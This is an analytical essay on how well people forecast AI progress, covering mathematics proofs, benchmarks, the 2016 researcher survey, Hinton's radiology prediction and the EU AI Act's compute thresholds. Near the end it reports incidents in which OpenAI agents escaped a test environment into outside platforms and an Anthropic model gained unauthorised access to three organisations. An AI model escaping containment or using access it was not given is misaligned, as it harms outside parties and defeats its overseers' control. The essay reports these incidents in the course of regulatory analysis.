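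In their written explanations, some experts with low forecasts relied on the two-year rule, but many argued that AI couldn't solve such a problem. One mathematician wrote that current AI seemed unable to do creative mathematics "at all", and others thought that a solution would need entirely new kinds of model. In June 2025 the Clay institute's president had said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. These people knew the mathematics well, but their judgements held for little more than a year.

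Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do it within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier-Stokes. Many panelists ignored or discounted the remark because Hassabis had an interest in making it. Discounting such remarks is sensible as a general rule, but Hassabis was right about the problem and only about two months off on the date, although OpenAI solved it first.

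People much closer to the work were surprised too. On September 1, OpenAI had its new model try all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A few months before the Riemann proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis, which may well have been true at the time.

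The achievements don't show that AI can do such work alone. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one that three mathematicians had proposed, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP's question allowed for human help, but Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so the two proofs may not settle it. An early group of 17 forecasters on the Metaculus question gave a median date of December 2035.

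### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

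That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The fairest comparison with March is therefore a rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months. The 30-point gap between Astra's two results shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model, such as the tools that help it keep track of what it has tried.

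Models also improved on the previous version of the test, but more slowly. Murphy and colleagues recorded a best score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2025, and Astra has now reached 95.8%. The history of that older test was a reason to expect the weakness models showed on a new test in March 2026 to be temporary, though hardly a reason to expect it to disappear by November. A forecaster who saw the March failures might still have taken them as a sign of a lasting weakness.

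### Easier to beat than real work

All the surprises so far come from tests and proofs, and a sceptic can fairly argue that these are the easiest things for AI to master. As in programming, a computer can check the answers, and the proof-checking software Lean lets a model test its own attempts at a proof millions of times. A manager deciding whether to close a factory has no such way to check the answer. Epoch AI's November trials on its own work also support the sceptic's argument.

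Mayland compares AI capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. LEAP asked experts what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving cars. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027. Mayland assumed that the share would double each year from 0.27% at the end of 2024, reaching about 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. If Mayland is right, the experts will have been too pessimistic about AI in mathematics and too optimistic about self-driving cars, much as the 2022 participants were wrong in opposite directions about benchmarks and hydrogen.

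In early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' by that summer. The models had not clearly beaten the superforecasters, but little of the expected gap remained.

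Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had argued in advance that a win by an AI model would mean less than it seemed. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. Many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to numbers helps a machine. Developers can also enter many models until one succeeds by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to say this, but its objections are sound and also apply to other benchmarks.

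### Whether forecasters will go on being too low

Forecasts for 2025 are the best evidence that forecasters don't have a permanent bias toward underestimating AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, one of machine learning research and one of mathematics, and fairly close on two more, which test computer use and software repair. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and partly because they expected companies not to publish high scores on a hacking test.

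Wrong forecasts also attract more attention than accurate ones, and 134 of the 172 questions from 2022 had no answer yet when the institute published its results. Still, forecasters underestimated AI's performance on difficult mathematics and programming in 2021, in 2022 and again in 2025, when they could have learned from the earlier errors. The evidence for a persistent bias is fairly good for AI capability in those two fields, but much weaker for other kinds of work. Forecasters may even overestimate adoption.

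The tendency to underestimate AI progress is harder to correct than to notice. Superforecasters have already raised their expectations, and a forecaster who now adds a bit more to every estimate is assuming that the next five years will resemble the last four. If a chip shortage slows the growth of training compute towards 2030, those estimates could be too high.

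## Ten-year predictions made in 2016, checked in 2026

The settled questions from the 2022 tournament looked at most three years ahead, but two predictions from 2016 have now had ten years to come true. In a survey, machine learning researchers gave dates for mathematics that were decades too late. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI and won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, was too early in predicting the end of radiology as a profession.

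### Ten predictions and what became of them

In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted (21%) responded. Those who didn't respond had, on average, spent longer in the field (11.1 years, against 8.6) and had about two-thirds more citations. These differences probably had little effect on the survey's forecasts, because neither seniority nor citations predicted how soon a respondent expected advanced AI.

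The researchers made forecasts for 32 concrete milestones. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone, and others gave the chances of reaching it within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and published the year in which the average curve reached 50%. Only 24 to 52 people considered each milestone, so a few unusual answers could move a published date by years.

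Twenty of the 32 dates fell within ten years. The table scores nine of the milestones and a separate prediction about truck drivers.

| Prediction | Expected | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About on time |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players, using video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of players in 2019, without raw video | Disputed |
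| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store worker | 2022 | Robots still folded more slowly than people in 2025 | At least three years late |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do it in 2021 | Three years early |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do it in 2023 | Three years early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025 | Partly achieved |
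| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | An AI-generated song topped a minor Billboard chart in 2025 | Disputed |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km, on two legs | 2028 | A robot ran a half-marathon in about 50 minutes in 2026 | Probably two years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 | About 25 years early |
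| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, unaided | 2059 | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, with human guidance | Over 30 years early, but disputed |

The predictions about mathematics have by far the largest errors. The 2059 milestone is also the hardest to score, because it requires a system to work "routinely and autonomously" and to think up the theorems as well as prove them. A mathematician guided the Riemann proof, and the conjecture dates from 1859, so on a strict reading AI arguably hasn't reached the milestone, though 2059 would still look much too late.

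Researchers in 2016 had little reason to expect this. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017. At the average growth rate Epoch AI found since 2010, training compute multiplies by 2.7 million in a decade, and nobody in 2016 had seen what a system trained on that scale could do.

The essay prediction required an essay that would both earn a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 those detectors looked for copied text, and a chatbot's essay usually passes them because its text is new. A teacher might still catch the student with a tool that looks for AI writing, but those tools make many mistakes, and the question was not about them. It is fair to count this prediction as achieved.

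The truck-driving question required machines to do the whole job better and more cheaply than human drivers, which is very unlikely to happen by the end of 2027. Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, but put an observer back in the cab within weeks at the truck maker's request. Motorway driving on a chosen route is also the easiest part of the job. Drivers have to back into crowded loading bays, secure their cargo and cope with snow as well.

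The StarCraft prediction is hard to check because AI developers stopped working on the game. DeepMind's AlphaStar received information through a special interface instead of watching the screen, and it didn't reliably beat the very best players before DeepMind turned to other problems. In later rounds of the survey, a task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, StarCraft may well already be feasible, though no system has formally passed the milestone.

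The song prediction has a similar problem. "Walk My Walk", credited to an AI-generated act, led Billboard's chart of country downloads in November 2025, but a few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart. It is also unclear how much of the song a person wrote.

The ten rows are a selection, so the share of early verdicts is weak evidence about the full list. Checking after only ten years makes distant predictions look too cautious, because a milestone expected in 2050 can only have come early or not be due yet. The researchers also expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049 and to work as a surgeon by 2053, and those dates could still prove too optimistic. The nearer dates are a fairer test, and the researchers did rather well on them. Most of their clear errors were about three years or less.

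### Every task or every job

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would surpass people at everything. They asked most respondents about high-level machine intelligence, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

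The two ought to have nearly the same date, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better, no job should be left over. Yet the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of the first within 45 years and of the second within 122 years. The gap persisted in two later rounds, as the figures in Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, show:

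| Survey | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Each respondent was randomly given one of the two questions, so the gap must come from the questions themselves. Grace and colleagues don't know which feature is responsible. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make complete automation seem further off than reading the abstract phrase "every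 task" does.

Some respondents may also have considered adoption, although the question's wording excluded it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of the review, but its human authors checked it. A researcher rushing through a questionnaire could easily make the same mistake.

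A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. In 2023, people asked to name a year for each given probability gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked to name a probability for each given year put the even chance at 34 years. The results should have matched, since both sets of answers describe the same probability curve. Grace and colleagues average the two because nobody knows which kind of question produces better forecasts.

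The published dates therefore depend partly on choices made after the answers were collected. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and combines the answers into a range from 2048 to 2103. That range is harder to quote than 2047, but it represents the researchers' uncertainty better. Journalists can correctly cite either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on whether they want AI to sound close or distant.

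### How the dates moved

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which four groups of experts gave even odds of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050. Its definition was looser than the 2016 survey's, since a machine only had to do most professions at least as well as a typical person. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). Walsh's own survey used nearly the same question as Grace's, and AI experts gave even odds by 2061 and roboticists by 2065.

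Surveyed researchers did not become noticeably more optimistic between 2016 and 2019, although the first GPT models appeared in that period. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among those who had also taken part in 2016, the combined date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also warns that the 2019 survey used a different definition.

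Grace's 2022 survey closed in early August, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It put the date at 2060, one year earlier than the 2016 estimate. The next survey, in October 2023, put it at 2047, another 13 years earlier.

A change in the sample could have caused some of that, because Grace's team expanded from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 responses, nearly four times as many as before. But respondents from the original two venues had much the same views as everyone else. The response rate was only 15%, and people with strong views about AI might have been keener to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that such bias was small, partly because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. One known bias made the forecast date too late, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected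 high-level machine intelligence sooner but were less likely to respond.

In 2016, researchers educated in Asia gave an average date 30 years away, while those educated in North America gave one 74 years away, although both groups published at the same conferences and answered the same question. This regional gap of 44 years is more than three times as large as the shift that followed ChatGPT.

The results for individual tasks are less clear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) compares predictions for 18 of the tasks with the 2016 results. Fifteen of the predicted dates had moved later. Part of this shift comes from the method, because the fitted curves start at the time of the survey. A task that AI had already done, such as writing a good essay, would still get a date in the future.

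The same researchers remained cautious about mathematics. In 2023 they predicted that AI would prove publishable theorems in 22 years and solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in 27. AI solved two Millennium Prize problems within about three years. It isn't clear that either solution met the survey's condition of being produced "without more input from humans", but even allowing for that, 27 years looks too long. The researchers expected AI to be able to physically wire a new house in 17 years, a decade before it could solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

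AI Impacts has since published a newer survey, of 1,580 researchers in 2024. Its title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the dates moved closer again. Those answers are two years old and predate AI agents that could do much useful work. But as recently as spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for a comparable milestone, so specialists in general do not necessarily now agree with AI companies' staff.

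### Hinton and the radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. Inside Story gives the fullest version of the remark, including a qualification that many retellings leave out: "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

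Gans, an economist who was in the room, remembers no objections from the other researchers on stage. The reasoning seemed strong because deep learning had just transformed image recognition, hospitals already stored scans digitally, and a computer could learn from more scans than a doctor sees in a lifetime. Training a radiologist in the United States takes five years after medical school, so a graduate starting in 2016 would have qualified in 2021, just when Hinton expected computers to outperform radiologists.

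Ten years later, radiologists are doing very well. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An official projection has US employment in radiology growing by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). The best-known figure comes from the Mayo Clinic, where the number of radiologists rose by 55% in nine years, to 400 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The Mayo Clinic is not typical, since it grew by about 5% a year and the national projection is 5% over a decade. Radiologists' pay is high partly because training places are limited, but employers would be unlikely to pay so much if software could do the job.

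Gans separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from the advice he drew from it. The prediction was partly right. AI tools now draft reports, flag urgent scans and interpret some kinds of image as well as trained radiologists, or sometimes better, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to sort mammograms by risk found 29% more cancers than those without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. People make errors in an estimated 3 to 5% of diagnostic images, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

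Still, a tool that reads mammograms well may be useless for a scan of the abdomen, where a radiologist might find any of hundreds of conditions. AI also makes mistakes a person would not. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that radiologists therefore have to evaluate each of its decisions, which uses up some of the time AI saves.

Hinton skipped several steps between a machine that reads scans well and a hospital that needs no radiologists. Someone must be liable when a scan is misread, and both hospitals and software companies have reason to want a licensed doctor's signature on the report. Regulators have cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, nearly all as aids to a doctor, and US rules on mammography require a qualified physician to interpret the images. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a study published in 2013, Dhanoa and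 colleagues followed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their time reading scans. They spent the rest on tasks such as performing procedures, supervising scans, teaching, and talking with patients and other doctors.

The last step he skipped was demand. Suppose reading takes up a share s of radiologists' time, AI cuts reading time to a fraction f of what it was, and the amount of imaging work grows by a factor Q. The number of radiologists needed then changes by a factor of

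Q × (1 − s × (1 − f))

With s at 0.36, software that did all the reading by itself would cut the need for radiologists by 36% if demand stayed the same. If demand grew by 56%, hospitals would need as many as before. A more realistic tool that removes 44% of the reading time, as in the Swedish trial, would cut the need by about 16%, and a 19% rise in demand would cancel that out. Demand for imaging keeps growing. The radiologists CNN spoke to named an ageing population as a likely cause, as older people need more scans. Faster reading could also encourage doctors to order more scans.

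Hinton has since said, according to The Decoder, that he was right about the general direction, but that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" instead of replacing them. He could still be right about replacement if AI learns to read every kind of scan and the law lets it work alone. Even so, a hospital system that followed his advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have had no newly qualified ones since 2021, in a decade when it needed more of them.

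### Where the pattern holds

Hinton's mistake and the researchers' dates for mathematics seem to suggest that specialists expect new capabilities too late and adoption too early, but the survey supports only the claim about capabilities. Grace's team asked when tasks would become feasible, so the late arrival of laundry-folding robots and much of the delay with trucks are errors in predicting capability. The evidence from 2016 about adoption comes mainly from one remark Hinton made on stage.

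The survey's results are better divided into work on a screen and work in the physical world. Code, essays and mathematics came earlier than predicted, while laundry came later. The running robot is an exception, but a race is more like a benchmark than a household chore, because engineers have one number to improve and can study the course in advance, whereas every heap of laundry is different.

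Accuracy also varies by type of specialist. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and AI experts had come closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd has long argued that AGI could arrive soon, so he has a stake in the result, though he also marks his own forecasts as too slow. Hinton, who worked part-time at Google in 2016, erred in the opposite direction from the survey's respondents, 82% of whom worked in academia. This fits Todd's finding, but a single remark from Hinton is weak evidence.

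The 2016 researchers thought their own job was the safest from automation. They expected it to take between 80 and 124 years for machines to be able to replace AI researchers, depending on the region where they had studied, which was about two to three times as long as they expected for surgeons. When people were asked in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more chose one in computing or mathematics than in any other field. By contrast, the median Anthropic employee expects AI to do nearly all the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. Even allowing for the different questions, at least one of these groups is badly wrong about its own work.

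## The EU AI Act: a law drafted before general-purpose models

Legislators have to forecast too, because a major law can take years to write and must then govern whatever technology exists when it applies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

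| Date | The law | AI at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is 11 months old |
| November 2021 | A first Council text exempts general-purpose systems | OpenAI drops the waiting list for GPT-3 |
| May 2022 | France proposes bringing them into the law | DeepMind has just published Chinchilla |
| November 2022 | EU ambassadors agree on duties for them, with details to follow | ChatGPT appears 12 days later |
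| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its own rules for foundation models | GPT-4 is three months old |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a final deal | Google announces Gemini |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | The first reasoning model appears six weeks later |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | OpenAI launches GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July |

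### Sorting AI by its purpose

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021) describes a ban on some harmful practices, mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, and lighter transparency rules for some low-risk ones. For example, a system that screens job applicants would face strict obligations, but a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

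The draft's approach works for software built to do one job. But GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it, so the same model could write adverts, summarise contracts or rank CVs. Under the draft, a company that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have been responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen, while OpenAI, which had chosen the data, would have had no duties.

### An exemption, then a change of mind

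The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, negotiates laws with the European Parliament. Slovenia, which then held the Council's six-month rotating chair, produced the first partial redraft of the Act. This redraft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), explicitly excluded general-purpose systems. Because such a system had no intended purpose, selling or using it "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. In a generous reading, Uuk describes this as the earliest hint that the systems might need their own treatment.

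France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and proposed deleting the exemption that May. Its version placed some duties on providers of general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The accompanying recital (an explanatory paragraph) listed image and speech recognition as examples, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The proposal covered the right category, but its drafters apparently still pictured fairly narrow tools.

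The member states' ambassadors unanimously backed a later version on November 18, 2022, so governments had agreed to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. But some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had consulted, studied the likely effects and written a further legal act specifying how (Council of the EU, 2022).

ChatGPT made that delay much harder to defend. In June 2023 the Parliament added requirements for "foundation models" to its version of the law, and these applied before a model was built into a product. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models, reportedly in part to protect European developers such as Mistral. France had argued in 2022 for including general-purpose AI in the law, but by the time it opposed strict rules it understood the technology better and had a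 promising company of its own.

### How the line came to be 10^25

The final negotiations produced two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

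Negotiators needed a way to decide which models belonged in the upper level. On November 28, 2023, the Council of the EU (2023) circulated a text that set two thresholds, more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute and at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Eight days later, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) dropped the user threshold and lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The lower compute threshold covered GPT-4, one of the best models in the world at the time, which the earlier one would have missed because GPT-4's training used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

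A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can try to show that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

Compute has practical advantages over user numbers and test scores as a threshold. User numbers aren't known until after a model's release, and test scores require a model to test. Developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it ends. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* relies on this to explain why providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The threshold also spares small companies, since a run of that size cost tens of millions of euros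 in early 2025.

Compute is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, because scaling laws predict its loss, not what it can do. The Act's recital on the threshold, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of those capabilities.

### How a fixed number ages

If the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, it passes a line set m times above it after

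ln m / ln g years

For a line ten times above the largest run and fourfold growth, that is

ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years

At the fivefold growth Epoch AI now reports, it takes about 1.4 years. The EU's line had no such head start, because GPT-4 was already twice above it when negotiators chose it. The abandoned line of 10^26 was five times GPT-4's compute, so at fourfold growth it would have lasted about 14 months. xAI released Grok 3, which by Epoch AI's estimate exceeded 10^26, in February 2025, 14 months after the deal. (The close match is partly luck, since Grok 3 overshot the line several times over.)

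By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, and the number has certainly risen since. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. These counts fit badly with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. Grok 4 used 50 times the threshold, so a model that barely crosses it used about 2% as much compute and is probably nowhere near today's frontier. Kumar and Manning found that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

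A fixed compute threshold also misses capable models as methods improve. Performance that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would now take about 4.5 × 10^23 if the compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take only 10^22. DeepSeek's V3 already outperformed the original GPT-4 with about a third of the threshold compute. Turning it into R1 took little more, so neither model would have met the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

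Distillation weakens the link further. DeepSeek trained its small R1 models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1 itself. If each was 5,000 tokens long, writing them took

2 × 37 billion × 800,000 × 5,000 ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train V3. The Act's recitals count compute used to generate training data, but a student model can still learn a good deal from a teacher that took a lot of compute to train, while adding almost nothing to its own total.

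Compute used at inference doesn't count towards the threshold. An operator can let a reasoning model write for an hour instead of a minute, or run a thousand copies as a team, without changing the model's legal classification. The Commission can take inference compute into account when it designates a model individually, but it then has to judge the model's capabilities, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

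The Act has a provision for some of these problems. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 shows that the Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold in the Act's first two years.

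There are reasonable arguments for leaving the compute threshold unchanged. Raising it would exempt some models from safety duties because better ones exist, which doesn't make the exempted models any less dangerous. Lowering it to cover efficient models would also subject many smaller developers to the rules. The definition refers to the most advanced models, while the public presumably cares about dangerous ones, and no single compute threshold will identify both for long.

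American governments have mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above that size, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, four weeks before Grok 3 came out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure and places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each year, a state agency must review the law's definitions, including the threshold, and recommend updates.

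### The newest rules came first

Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models last, but these were among the first parts of the Act to take effect. They have applied since August 2025, though developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 draft, were originally due on August 2, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The EU has since postponed many of them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

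In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In mid-April 2026, less than four months before the original deadline, governments were still negotiating other parts of the package. One was a six-month grace period for developers who had to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The EU postponed the original deadline shortly before it arrived, after companies had spent years preparing for it.

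Many details of the rules for general-purpose models are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Uuk reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has more than 125 staff and a panel of 60 independent scientists. Since August 2 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order restrictions or a recall, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales. At Anthropic's August rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

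The Commission soon sent providers formal questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that it also admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of December 6, and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

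### Agents that escaped before release

Those requests concern two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents, because Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market.

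In the companies' favor, the Act is product legislation, as the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares, and its main concepts concern putting products on sale or into service. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. A company can plausibly argue that it never supplied such a model to anyone in Europe.

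The Commission replies that the duties apply over a model's whole life, from the start of its large pretraining run. Its best textual argument is Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". If the exemption covered everything before release, that word would have little effect, as would the duty to notify the Commission while a model is still in training. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an agent that escapes by accident.

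In 2025, the European Commission described these early duties as applying to models "intended for" the market. Its case therefore looks fairly strong for a model that a company was preparing to sell, and much weaker for one it meant to keep in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the evaluation group Apollo Research, analysed both sides of this question about seven months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the ambiguity was already known. California's law is clearer on this point because it expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

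Even a win for the Commission might not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators might instead require measures such as restricting internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

### Foresight or procedure

The 2021 draft did not address general-purpose models, which looks like a failure of foresight by the Commission, since GPT-3 had been public for nearly a year. The Future of Life Institute (Uuk's employer) and others warned about the gap in a consultation that August. Uuk later helped shape the provisions that filled it, and so has an interest in saying the warning was clear, but comments collected by the Council of the EU (2021) independently support this. In them, Belgium cautioned that "AI systems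 can be repurposed for various uses".

The claim that nobody could have known is harder to defend, because legislators only needed to notice that one model could serve many purposes, which was already true in 2020. They didn't need to predict how fast language models would improve, which forecasters and researchers badly underestimated, or that a chatbot would gain 100 million users in about two months, which few people expected. Slovenia's text shows that governments had noticed by November 2021 that one model could serve many purposes and initially chose to do nothing about it.

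Most of the delay was procedural. The political deal came about 32 months after the Commission's proposal, and another 32 months passed before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The second period went to final drafting, formal votes and deliberate grace periods for companies and regulators. Legislators had already agreed on what to do by then, so lack of foresight can't explain it. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases about 70-fold in 32 months.

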